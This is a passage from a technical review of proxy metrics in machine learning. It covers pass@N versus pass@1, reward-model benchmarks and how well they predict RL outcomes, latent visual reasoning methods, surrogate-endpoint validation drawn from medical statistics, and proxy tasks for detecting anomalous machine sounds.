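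Whether the inversion matters depends on how the model will be used. The last checkpoint is better for a user who receives one answer, but the first is better for a system that can check many answers, such as a theorem prover. Some of the first checkpoint's advantage is probably luck, since a model that spreads its guesses widely over plausible numbers will hit many correct answers in 4,000 attempts.

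Chen, Raventós and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. With each epoch, the model gave a higher probability to its top answer, and many of these answers were wrong. They also measured how a training step on new examples would change the loss for pass@256. Early in the first epoch, examples of every difficulty lowered this loss, but near the end of the epoch the easiest examples raised it. The two-parameter model earlier illustrated the same change in gradient direction, which here occurs within a single pass through the data.

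They wrongly treat minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising pass@1, but the two objectives share only their optimum, a perfect model. In the worked example, pass@1 doubles while the average cross-entropy worsens from 3.00 to 4.26, because the logarithm heavily penalises the probability of 0.1%. Measuring cross-entropy on held-out questions would therefore have revealed a problem that accuracy didn't show. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that held-out loss predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning well.

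To test their explanation, Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained models directly on pass@N, using −log(1 − (1 − p)^N) as the loss for each example. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a factor that shrinks as p grows. With N = 256, the factor is about 0.88 for an answer with a probability of 0.1% and almost zero at 5%, so an example has little effect on training once its answer is likely to appear among the N attempts. Models trained this way were less confident and did better with many attempts.

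With written reasoning, the inversion mostly disappears. Ordinary cross-entropy training raised pass@1 from 4.3% to 9.0% and pass@64 from 51.2% to 61.7% between the first and third epochs. By the fifth epoch, pass@1 had risen to 9.9% and pass@64 had fallen to 60.9%, a drop small enough to be noise. Pass@1 is therefore a good proxy for pass@64 at first but later stops being informative.

### Reward models that rank answers well

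Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people or another model preferred one. If the two answers score r_A and r_B, the reward model's probability that A is the better one is

P(A is better) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, while scores of 20 and 10 give a probability of almost 1. An accuracy benchmark counts both cases the same, because it checks only whether the better answer scored higher.

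Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. Only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model's accuracy in ranking answers ought to be a good proxy for its success at selection. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this and found that it is. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, and for most prompts the reward model has to find the one good answer among four. The study also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from a single language model on seven other benchmarks. Average scores on RewardBench 2 and on the selection task correlated at 0.87.

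With 113 models, this correlation can't depend on just two or three of them, as the one in the five-model experiment did. But the models vary widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so the benchmark is probably less good at telling the best few apart. All the answers also came from one language model.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1% over nine benchmarks. A comparable model trained directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3%. Low-scoring reward models led to worse results, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on their own benchmark all brought the language model to about the same level as direct training. Reward-model accuracy was therefore a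 good proxy only up to a threshold.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They came from a different line of models than the language model they were used to train, and often failed to improve it. A developer who chose the top-ranked reward model could therefore get a worse result than one who chose a middling one from the same line as the language model. As with the progressive and single-block designs, a difference between groups can make a reasonable score point the wrong way. Here, though, the researchers identified the grouping and tested it at a second setting of the algorithm.

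### Why the spread of scores matters

Lineage is one thing that an accuracy benchmark misses. Another is the size of the differences between scores, and a small example shows why reinforcement learning depends on it. Suppose a language model gives three possible answers the probabilities p_i, computed from adjustable scores θ_i by the usual softmax. The reward model scores them r_i, and r̄ is the average score under those probabilities. Raising θ_i changes the expected reward at the rate

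p_i (r_i − r̄)

so an answer becomes more likely in proportion to how far its score lies above the average. Compare two reward models on the same answers:

| Answer | True quality | Probability | Narrow scores | Wide scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worst | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| B | Middle | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| C | Best | 0.2 | 0.52 | 1.0 |

The narrow reward model orders all three pairs correctly, while the wide one reverses A and B. Both would choose C in best-of-N selection, but in training the push towards C is 0.2 × (0.52 − 0.507) = 0.0026 with the narrow scores and 0.2 × (1.0 − 0.25) = 0.15 with the wide ones, nearly 58 times as large. In this set-up, the squared length of the whole gradient cannot exceed the variance of the scores, so a low variance guarantees slow learning however accurate the ranking is.

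Noam Razin and co-authors made this argument more generally in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow, and that a less accurate one with more varied scores can do better. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) had reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than highly accurate ones. If the most accurate reward models gave less varied scores, that could explain the result, but so could other differences between the reward models.

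A developer can partly correct for narrow scores by rescaling them. GRPO does this for each question by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. That restores the size of the update but also magnifies any errors in small differences. The variance of the scores also depends on which answers the language model tends to write, so the same reward model can train one model well and another poorly. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't measure this. RewardBench 2 partly addresses the problem in one of its six areas, which compares the gap between right and wrong answers with the spread among equally good ones.

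### A negative correlation over six reward models

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report what looks like an inverted reward-model benchmark. They studied whether reward models can recognise what a particular user would prefer, and ranked six models by their scores on an older benchmark and by how well they worked in best-of-N selection and PPO. The correlation between the benchmark ranking and the performance ranking, with more weight on the top places, was −0.07 for best-of-N selection and −0.15 for PPO. They conclude that the older benchmark penalises the best reward models.

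An ordinary rank correlation on the same data is slightly positive, at 0.09 and 0.03, so the older benchmark is better described as uninformative. The evidence for the new benchmark is also weak. Its correlations are 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for PPO by the same measure, and two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation of 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time.

Ma and colleagues defend their rankings with confidence intervals based on roughly a thousand questions per area. These intervals have the same weakness as the bootstrap in the five-model experiment, because more questions don't make up for having only six models. Several of them overlap. The comparison also favours the new benchmark, because the judge scored the final answers using the same personal criteria that Ma and colleagues had used to build their test pairs.

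### When step accuracy and answer selection disagree

Process reward models score each step of a solution. To compare whole solutions, a developer can multiply the step scores or take the lowest one. Step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 multiply to 0.32, while three scores of 0.7 multiply to 0.34, so the second solution ranks higher even though the first has two higher-scoring steps. In 2023 an OpenAI team led by Hunter Lightman found that a reward model trained on step labels selected correct solutions to competition problems more often than one trained only on final answers.

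A process reward model that judges steps more accurately can get a lower best-of-N score. Suppose a solution to the employee problem gives 600 × 30/100 = 160 and 600 × 10/100 = 80. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the solution still reaches 240 and then the correct answer, 360. A process reward model that catches the errors will rank this solution low. If the remaining candidates have wrong final answers, a benchmark that checks only the final answer will count this as a failure and give a higher score to a model that missed both errors and chose the solution.

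*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes this conflict in practice. It reports that language models often reach correct answers through flawed steps, and that tolerating such solutions inflates a process reward model's best-of-N score. Best-of-N accuracy is therefore a misleading proxy if the developer wants sound reasoning, though step accuracy may look misleading to a developer who only wants correct answers.

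## Training methods that make the supervised states matter

Vision-language models can usually answer without their latents, so several groups have changed which information the model can use, what the loss rewards, or which latents the loss supervises. Some of their results are also relevant to whether closer alignment goes with worse answers.

### Removing the other routes

Park and colleagues closed every path from the image to the answer except one. Their method, CVRR (Causal Visual Recurrent Reasoning), has no oracle latents and no alignment loss. For the umbrella question it works like this:

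1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes the photograph and the question together through its first 21 layers. The hidden states of the question's words become the starting latent state, h₁, and those of the image become a fixed visual record, v.
2. Layer 21 runs three more times with a small trainable adapter. Each time it receives the latest latent state and the same v, and the next latent state is the average of its output and the previous one.
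3. The model discards v and everything else it has stored from the image. The remaining layers write the answer from the final state, h₄, and from stored states K of a separate run on the question without the image.

Training adjusts only the adapter, about 0.03% of the model's parameters, to minimise the cross-entropy averaged over the answer's tokens y₁, …, yₙ:

L = −(1/n) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | earlier answer tokens, h₄, K)

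The researchers chose the layer by swapping the image's hidden states between examples with the same question but different answers. They placed the loop where such a swap still strongly affected the answer, just before the effect began to decline.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. For MMVP it counts only pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly, and a dash means that the paper reports no result:

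| Model | V\*Bench | MMVP pairs | BLINK | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.6 | 47.3 | 55.0 | 50.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 80.6 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 44.7 |
| CVRR | 81.2 | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.7 |
| CVRR stopped at h₁ | 75.4 | 22.7 | – | – |
| CVRR without v in the loop | 69.1 | 18.0 | – | – |
| LVR with other routes removed | 35.6 | 0.7 | 37.9 | 26.2 |

CVRR beats plain fine-tuning by one question on V\*Bench, one pair on MMVP and about two points on the other benchmarks. So a model can lose its usual routes from image to answer and stay about as accurate, but these results are little evidence that it reasons better.

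The gap of more than 45 points between CVRR and the retrained LVR is weaker evidence about the two ways of reasoning than it seems, because CVRR starts from the question's hidden states, which already scored 75.4% with no loop and no training, whereas LVR had to carry everything from the image in its latents. When Park and colleagues retrained CVRR to start from question states computed without the image, accuracy fell to 37.2%, although the loop could still access the image at every step.

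The loop also contributes less than it appears to. It raised the MMVP pair score from 22.7% to 52.7%, but the ordinary model scored 47.3% before its other routes were closed, so most of the gain only recovers lost performance. The version without v did worse than the model with no loop, so its 12-point deficit on V\*Bench includes some damage from the retrained layer.

Park and colleagues did measure dependence. Replacing the final state with one from an example with a different answer cut V\*Bench accuracy from 81.2% to 14.0%. In MMVP pairs whose two images share a question, exchanging the states cut accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%. The two MMVP figures must add up to 100%, because after the exchange the upper layers receive exactly what they would have received for the other image, and so give that image's answer. The exchange therefore checks that the code closes the other routes, and the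 two figures would add up to 100% for any model built this way.

They also tested whether the loop uses the image, and found that it does. They combined the starting state from one image with the visual record of another, and compared the results with those of a version in which the loop could not read the record. Reading a correct record improved the results from wrong starting states by 14.8 points, and reading a wrong record worsened the results from correct starting states by the same amount.

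### Penalising predictions that ignore the latents

Luo and colleagues leave the image in place and change the loss. Their method, AnchorSim, starts from the Mirage-style model whose latents they had found they could disturb without lowering its accuracy, and trains it for one more epoch. At each token of the written reasoning, the model makes one prediction as usual and another with its earlier latents masked. The anchoring loss is

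L_anchor = −JSD(p_full, p_blind)

averaged over tokens. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and at most ln 2, or 0.69, when they have nothing in common. Gradients flow only through the full prediction, so training can't lower the loss simply by making the blind prediction worse.

This loss rewards any difference, in either direction. Suppose the blind prediction gives "blue" and "red" a probability of 0.5 each. If the latents raise "blue" to 0.9, the divergence is 0.10. If they lower "blue" to 0.1, the divergence is also 0.10, although the umbrella is blue. A distillation loss has to supply the direction. A slowly updated copy of the model acts as a teacher that knows the correct answer, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions:

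L = L_distill + λ · L_anchor

The paper defines the blind branch inconsistently. Its formula masks only the latents, but its introduction describes a branch that also lacks the image. If the image is also removed, the model could satisfy the loss by relying more on the image, and the loss would no longer specifically train reliance on the latents.

Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 59.7% to 62.4%, and improved on each one. The largest gain was on questions about depth and distance, where accuracy rose from 77.3% to 86.4%. The headline gain of 13.5 points is measured against the untuned model, and most of it came before the new loss was added.

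Part of the remaining 2.7 points could come from the extra epoch or from a teacher that was given the answers. An ablation partly rules this out, because adding the anchoring loss to distillation improved all three benchmarks tested, most of all V\*Bench, by 4.2 points or eight questions. Subtracting that gain puts distillation alone at about 78.5% on V\*Bench, one question below the model it started from, so the improvement there seems to come from the anchoring. The comparison still lacks a model fine-tuned on the same data without latents.

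Luo and colleagues then repeated the test in which the model rewrites everything after a disturbed latent block. AnchorSim roughly doubled the share of altered answers, to between 29% and 37%. Changes to the text had similar effects on both models, so AnchorSim did not just make the model more fragile in general.

The accuracies are more informative than the flips. The AnchorSim model scored 60% on this test and lost up to nine points when the researchers disturbed its latents, which brought it close to its predecessor's 52%. We would expect this if the latents now supplied the extra accuracy. If AnchorSim had only moved existing computation into the latents, we would expect about 52% in normal use and less after a disturbance.

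### Supervising the latents that the model generates

ReaLVR, the method in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, adds supervision of the latents that the model generates without teacher forcing. During reinforcement learning, the model generates eight latents from its own earlier ones, and gradients flow back through the whole sequence.

The right target, p⁺, is the average embedding of the patches in the annotated region. Sixteen averages from other examples serve as wrong targets. For the latent z_t, the margin and the loss are

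g_t = cos(z_t, p⁺) − max cos(z_t, p⁻)

L_ev = Σ w_t · max(0, 0.5 − g_t)

where the maximum in the margin is over the wrong targets p⁻. Suppose a latent has a cosine of 0.75 with the umbrella's region and 0.70 with the most similar wrong region. Its margin is 0.05, so it adds 0.45 w_t to the loss. A latent with cosines of 0.60 and 0.10 has a margin of 0.50 and adds nothing. Raw cosine would prefer the first latent, which hardly identifies the umbrella. The margin also removes the reward for a constant vector, which on average is no closer to the right target than to a wrong one.

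The weights w_t are larger for latents that receive more attention from the correct answer than from wrong answers the model has sampled. Every latent also gets a small, equal share of the weight.

One experiment varied the targets and the weights separately. The last column of the table comes from pairs of images, an original and an edited version for which the same question has a different answer, and gives the share of pairs in which the model answered both correctly. Its first entry is an average calculated here from four published results:

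| Loss on the model's own latents | Accuracy over five benchmarks (%) | Both images correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (LVR with reinforcement learning) | 60.4 | 5.6 |
| Right target, equal weights | 61.5 | 22.4 |
| Right target, answer-based weights | 62.2 | 36.8 |
| Right and wrong targets, equal weights | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| Right and wrong targets, answer-based weights | 63.6 | 59.2 |

These results count against any general claim that alignment scores are inverted. The second row uses a plain cosine loss with no wrong targets, and accuracy rose by 1.1 points, several times the standard deviation of 0.2 between training runs. If a closer match to the relevant region usually made answers worse, a loss that rewards the match should have lowered accuracy. The full method also did better on a separate measure of visual alignment. In its middle layers, attention from the answer to the annotated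 region was about twice that to background areas of the same size, compared with at most 1.3 times in LVR. Alignment and accuracy can therefore improve together, and the negative correlation in the five-model experiment must depend on something more specific, such as the progressive design or the teacher-forced cosine.

The paper shows that training for alignment can help, but not that an alignment score would rank these models correctly, because it reports no cosine between the finished ReaLVR model's latents and their targets. The plain cosine loss also stops at a cosine of 0.5, so it never pushes the latents towards an exact copy, and stronger pressure might do harm. Attention to the right region was about as strong for wrong answers as for correct ones.

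Some of ReaLVR's gain over LVR may reflect a weak baseline. In this study, LVR scored 64.2% on MMVP and ReaLVR scored 72.0%, but Park and colleagues measured 71.0% for LVR and 70.3% for the untuned model. The paper does include the untuned model for Qwen3-VL-235B, and ReaLVR beat it by 1.2 to 1.9 points on three benchmarks. ReaLVR also consistently beat LVR with reinforcement learning on the other four base models with a full set of scores, by 0.6 to 3.1 points.

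The edited images allow a closer comparison with ordinary training. One control model had the same base, examples, reward and number of updates as ReaLVR but no latents. It got both images right in 49% to 54% of pairs, depending on the type of edit, while ReaLVR managed 68% to 73%. The edited image came second in the same conversation, so a model that repeated its first answer failed. LVR mostly did this, and it answered only 8% to 11% of the edited images correctly. The test thus measures both perception and whether a model revises its earlier answer. The control has no published scores on the five standard benchmarks.

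ReaLVR also gives the best evidence that the answers depend on what the latents contain. Inserting all eight latents from the edited image while keeping the original image raised the share of answers that were correct for the edited image by 46.8 points, compared with 5.8 in LVR. Latents from an unrelated image raised it by only 0.2 points.

### Learning latents without a fixed target

ReaLVR still needs someone to mark the right region, and for many tasks nobody knows what a useful intermediate image would show. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses no intermediate targets. Its method, LIVR, adds 16 new tokens after the question. In the first stage of training, the question and the answer can't attend to the image, so visual information can reach the answer only through the new tokens. The loss is cross-entropy on the answer alone.

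The second stage uses the same loss but restores normal attention. LIVR's latents are part of the input and have learned embeddings, so the model never has to generate them. This makes them more like pause tokens than like LVR's latents.

The comparison with plain fine-tuning is unusually clean. Both methods trained for ten epochs on the same 1,000 examples per task. The table gives average accuracy over nine perception tasks. The last column is calculated here and leaves out functional correspondence, which asks the model to match points with the same function on different objects:

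| Base model | Plain fine-tuning (%) | LIVR (%) | Gain (points) | Gain without one task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.6 | 67.9 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 74.1 | 77.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 63.7 | 69.3 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

On that one task, plain fine-tuning left two of the base models below the 25% expected from guessing, so a large difference there is mostly due to the baseline's failure. The gains on the other tasks are smaller but consistent. When Li, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on six tasks together, LIVR scored 72.4% and plain fine-tuning 69.6%.

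The conference version of Li, Shang and colleagues' paper adds a much larger gain on a spatial benchmark, where LIVR scored 85.6% and plain fine-tuning scored 58.3%. On another spatial benchmark, ordinary reinforcement learning beat LIVR, 69.7% to 66.7%. Both baseline figures come from another group's paper, so the baselines may have been trained differently from LIVR.

The first stage forces the answer to depend on the latents, but the second lets the model bypass them again. If the final model does so, the bottleneck might have helped only by changing the weights. Higher accuracy alone can't show whether the final model still uses the latents.

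### Optimising latents in a frozen model

Freezing the weights does separate them. Zhang, Tao and colleagues, who had improved an untrained model with donated latents, do this and adjust four latents for each question at inference.

The method begins with alignment. Each latent gets two image patches that the question attends to strongly and four that it attends to weakly, with different patches for different latents. Five gradient steps then move each latent towards the strongly attended patches and away from the weakly attended ones. The method needs no annotated boxes or correct answers.

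They then try random changes to the latents over 15 steps and favour the ones that earn a higher reward:

R = (1/3) Σₖ max(0, Eₖ − Eₖ₊₁)

Eₖ is the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens at latent k, and it is low when the model is confident. The reward is high when confidence grows along the sequence. For example, if the four entropies are 2.0, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.0, the reward is (0.5 + 0 + 0.6)/3 = 0.37.

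Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on all eight of the main benchmarks, by 1.9 to 8.7 points and by 4.2 on average. On MMVP, its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 72.0% after alignment and to 73.0% after the confidence stage. Most of that gain came from alignment, which makes the latents resemble relevant parts of the image, so this is further evidence against a general inversion. Alignment alone did not always help. On MMMU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, it lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and accuracy rose, by 0.6 points, only when both stages were used.

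Removing the optimised latents lowered MMVP accuracy by 4.3 points, exactly the amount they had added. The model is frozen, so removing them leaves the original model, and any gain has to come through the latents. Swapping the latents between questions lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, to below the original score, so the model does worse with latents for the wrong picture than with none.

The drawback is that each answer took 3.7 seconds instead of 2.9. Here too, there is no comparison with a version fine-tuned on ordinary question-answer pairs.

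The confidence reward is itself a proxy. It doesn't depend on which token the model becomes confident about, so the model would also earn it by growing more confident in a wrong answer or in the marker that closes the latent block. On a benchmark of visual illusions, accuracy peaked at 15 steps of this stage and then declined, which Zhang, Tao and colleagues attributed to over-optimisation. They ended the stage at the peak.

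### Dependence as a proxy

If alignment doesn't guarantee that a model uses its latents, a developer might instead score models by how much their answers change when the latents change. This score can mislead in the same way, because a model can become very sensitive to a latent without reasoning any better.

Suppose a model answers 80% of multiple-choice questions correctly from the image. Training could teach it to work out the answer as before, write the answer's letter into a latent, and read it back. Its accuracy would still be 80%, but replacing its latents with ones from questions with other answers might cut that to 10%. The measured dependence on the latents would be 70 points, even though they hadn't improved accuracy.

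CVRR comes fairly close to this. The table compares the loss of accuracy after a change to the latents with the gain over the closest available baseline:

| Method and test | Loss when latents change (points) | Gain (points) | Baseline for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVRR, V\*Bench | 67.2 | 0.6 | Plain fine-tuning |
| AnchorSim, perturbation test | up to 9 | 8 | Same model before AnchorSim |
| Optimised latents, MMVP | 7.0 | 4.3 | Same model without latents |

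The tests and baselines differ too much to rank the methods, but CVRR shows both the largest dependence on its latent state and the smallest gain. Its answers depend on that state because no other information from the image is left, so they would depend on it however little the loop contributed.

ReaLVR shows a similar contrast within one model. Its answers often followed latents from an edited image, but skipping the latents lowered average accuracy over four benchmarks by only 3.0 points, and by 0.7 on MMVP. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is loose. It still suggests that the latents can determine the answer when they conflict with the image and add much less when they agree with it.

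Dependence could even become an inverted proxy. AnchorSim's anchoring loss falls whenever the latents change a prediction, including a correct one. With a large enough λ, training could produce latents that change correct answers, and the dependence score would rise as accuracy fell. The distillation loss is meant to prevent this, but Luo and colleagues report no results for different values of λ, so the value at which it would stop working is unknown.

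Dependence still matters, since latents that never affect an answer can't be where the reasoning happens. But it is only a minimum requirement. On standard benchmarks, LIVR shows the largest gains over a matched, plainly fine-tuned model, and it stops forcing dependence before training ends.

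## How to validate a training signal before using it as a metric

Closeness to a reference vector can mislead a developer, and so can dependence on the latents. A score that doubles as a training loss therefore needs a test against accuracy before anyone ranks models by it. For latent tokens, the test could go like this:

1. Measure the score under inference conditions. The latents should come from free running, on the same questions as the accuracy test. Centre the vectors first, and compare the result with what the best constant vector would score.
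2. Check that the score can tell the models apart. If two seeds of one design differ as much as two designs do, a ranking by score is mostly noise.
3. Change the score on purpose. Take three designs and train each with two weights on the auxiliary loss, with the weight λ at zero, and with shuffled targets, using three seeds every time. Then train many more designs once each.
4. Compare score and accuracy within each design as well as across designs, because pooling can reverse the relation.
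5. Choose checkpoints by accuracy on held-out target questions, and report accuracy on a different set.
6. Keep at least one measure out of both training and selection, such as a latent-replacement test or an unused benchmark.

Training the same design with different weights shows what happens when the score changes but the design doesn't. Repeating runs with different seeds shows how much of any change is noise. The runs with λ at zero and with shuffled targets are the two controls missing from the five-model experiment. Three designs under four conditions with three seeds make 36 runs, and one run for each of 27 further designs brings the total to 63. At the 5 to 12 GPU-hours per run that Zhang and colleagues report, this would take roughly 300 to 750 GPU-hours. That is a lot of compute for one paper on a small model, but reasonable for validating a metric that a whole field relies on.

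### The Prentice criterion

Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem since 1989, when Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, review the methods that followed. Prentice wanted a surrogate for which a test of "no treatment effect" would also be a valid test of "no effect on the true outcome". His central condition, in the notation of *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017), is

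T ⊥ Y | S

In words, once we know the surrogate S, the treatment T tells us nothing more about the outcome Y. For reasoning models, T is the training method, S the score and Y the accuracy. Given the score, knowing how a developer trained the model should not improve the prediction of its accuracy. A simple version fits the line

accuracy = a + b · score + c · method

where the method is 1 for the new design and 0 for the old one. The criterion requires c to be zero.

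Cosine fails this test on the five vision-language models. The progressive models average 13.4 points less on V\*Bench than the single-block models. If accuracy rises with cosine as it does among the single-block models, the gap at equal cosine is about 17 points, so c is about −17. A related measure is the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains, which *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis* traces to Freedman and co-authors. Here it is 1 − 17.1/13.4, or roughly −0.3. It is negative because adjusting for cosine widens the gap between the designs, whereas adjusting for a good surrogate would eliminate it. The estimate is fragile because no progressive model has a cosine near those of the single-block models and the slope comes almost entirely from D-LVR.

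Passing the test would not be conclusive either. Researchers usually check that the treatment effect is no longer statistically significant after the adjustment, as *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* does for a multiple sclerosis drug. A small experiment can meet that standard just because it is too noisy to detect an effect. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives low power as a main reason why single trials could rarely validate a surrogate.

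Adjusting for a score in a regression is also different from setting it in an experiment, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out. A common cause, such as a better learning rate, may improve both the latents and the answers, so the procedure includes different weights and shuffled targets.

### Surrogacy at the level of trials

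Later methods combine many trials and separate two kinds of association. In an individual-level association, patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. In a trial-level association, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. If αᵢ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i and βᵢ is its effect on the outcome, the trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that αᵢ explains.

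In this analogy, each patient corresponds to a question and each trial to a comparison between two training methods. Individual-level evidence shows whether a model answers correctly more often when its latents match their oracles well. Trial-level evidence shows whether training changes that raise the match score more also raise accuracy more. A developer choosing between methods needs trial-level evidence.

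The first kind, individual-level association, is easier to get and can be misleading. A large, well-lit umbrella is easy to encode and name, so every model might have better latents and better answers on such photographs, even if improving the latents did nothing for the answers. British guidance quoted by Weir and Taylor warns against relying on patient-level association alone. A more lenient rule in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) lets a surrogate that fails at the trial level qualify as "reasonably likely" if its individual-level odds ratio is significantly above 3. An odds ratio of 3 would correspond, for example, to 80% accuracy on questions with well-matched latents and 57% on the rest. This rule would be too lenient for ranking training methods.

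Trial-level evidence also needs many trials. The five-model experiment gives four comparisons with the same LVR baseline, so one unlucky LVR run would shift all four. In a simulation of cancer trials, *Metrics to find a surrogate endpoint of OS in metastatic oncology trials* (2021) found that the trial-level R² varied more with 5 studies than with 15.

With enough trials, a developer can calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that reliably predicts some improvement in the outcome. Suppose the fitted line is

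change in accuracy = 20 · (change in score) − 1

and predictions from it are uncertain by 2 points either way. The lower end of the prediction is above zero only when the score rises by more than 0.15. A method that raises the score by 0.05 would then still need an accuracy test.

### How many questions and how many models

With 191 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of a model's score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 191), or 3.3 points. To detect a difference d between two models that answer separate sets of questions, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

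n = 2p(1 − p) · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

questions. For p = 0.7 and a difference of 1.5 points, like the one between LVR and N-LVR, this gives 14,600, or roughly 15,000. The 13-point gap between the designs needs only about 210.

A paired test needs fewer questions because both models answer the same ones, and only those that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. If these make up a share q of the benchmark, then n is about 7.84q/d²:

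| Questions that only one model gets right (%) | Questions needed to detect 1.5 points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,700 |
| 15 | 5,200 |
| 42 | 14,600 |

The last row shows the case where the two models' errors are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. Models from the same base usually agree much more often than this. Even in the best of these cases, V\*Bench has about a ninth of the questions needed.

The number of independent models needed to detect a correlation r, again with 80% power, is about

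n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

This gives 29 models to detect a correlation of 0.5 and 85 to detect one of 0.3. A true correlation of 0.9 needs only 7, so a small study is enough to detect a very strong relation if the models are independent.

Models that share a design and differ only in seed are not independent data points. If six designs have five seeds each, and models of the same design correlate at 0.9, a standard correction for clustered data divides the 30 models by 1 + 4 × 0.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 6.5 independent models. Extra seeds help to measure noise, but new designs do far more to make an estimated correlation reliable.

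Noise in measured accuracy further increases the number of models needed. If true accuracy varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measurement has an independent error of 3.3 points, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.26. Detecting a correlation that small takes about 116 models. The correlation shrinks less when all models answer the same questions, because they then share much of the error.

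### Twenty-one tests on machine sounds

*Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection* (Shin and Lee, 2026) reports a broader validation in another field. Engineers want to detect faulty machines by their sound but have few recordings of faults. They train a network on normal sounds, using a substitute task such as identifying the machine, and use the network's features to detect anomalies. Shin and Lee tested across nine types of machine whether models that did better on the substitute task also detected anomalies better.

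They measured detection in three ways. A linear probe separated normal from faulty sounds, either under recording conditions it had trained on or under new ones. The third measure used no fault labels to build its score, only a sound's distance from the normal sounds in feature space. The table gives the rank correlation between the task score and each measure:

| Substitute task | Models | Probe, same conditions | Probe, new conditions | Distance |
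|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the sound | 9 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.78 |
| Identify the machine (cross-entropy) | 5 | −0.30 | −0.70 | 0.70 |
| Identify the machine (ArcFace) | 5 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Separate the machine from noise | 8 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Match altered copies (SimCLR) | 5 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| Match altered copies (SimSiam) | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Pre-trained audio models | 8 | −0.57 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

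None of the 21 correlations was significant after a correction for multiple tests, but this is weak evidence against a relationship because the groups are so small. Even a perfect ordering of five models has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017, which is significant under this correction only if at least seven of the 21 tests are. ArcFace, a loss that pushes classes apart, produced a perfect order on the distance measure, but the correlation was still not significant.

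The sign of a correlation can depend on which measure the proxy is compared with. For the five cross-entropy classifiers, the same score correlates at −0.70 with one measure of detection and at +0.70 with another, although their scores range only from 96.98% to 97.55%, which is very little variation to rank by. In the six groups that Shin and Lee trained themselves, the score's correlation with the distance measure is always positive, from 0.67 to 1.00, but they caution that larger networks may simply do better on both. A developer has to decide what the target is before validating a proxy for it, because otherwise some measure will probably agree with the proxy by chance.

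SimSiam's training signal was inversely related to detection, but the SimSiam row of the table does not show this because its scores measure how evenly the features spread out. SimSiam trains a network to give two altered copies of a recording similar features, much as an alignment loss pulls a latent towards its oracle. As network depth increased, the distance between the copies fell steadily from 0.24 to 0.03, while detection with the probe fell from 56.0% to 49.4%, where 50% is chance. Calculated from the published figures, agreement between the copies correlates with the three measures of detection at −0.9, −0.9 and −0.8. The features were becoming more alike for all recordings, which resembles latent collapse. Five networks is again a very small sample, and the pattern did not recur when Shin and Lee used a different family of encoders.

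They also compared ways of choosing a checkpoint, for two of the tasks and two machines. Choosing by the task score gave a lower median than choosing by the training loss in three of the four comparisons, with medians of 70.1% and 77.2% in one of them. Both rules fell short of the best available checkpoint by a median of 2 to 7 points. That gap is a somewhat inflated estimate of what held-out target data could recover, because the best checkpoint was chosen on the test data.

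A training task can be useful even when its score cannot rank the models it produces. When Shin and Lee used the same encoder family for every task, training with cross-entropy to identify machines gave the best detectors on all three measures, although the task's score could not rank those detectors. They recommend testing separately whether a task is useful and whether its score ranks models, and repeating both tests with other encoders.

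### Twenty-seven image encoders

In *What matters for Representation Alignment*, Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) studied a proxy for choosing the encoder in REPA, a method that aligns an image generator with a frozen encoder. Developers had tended to assume that encoders with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, would make better alignment targets.

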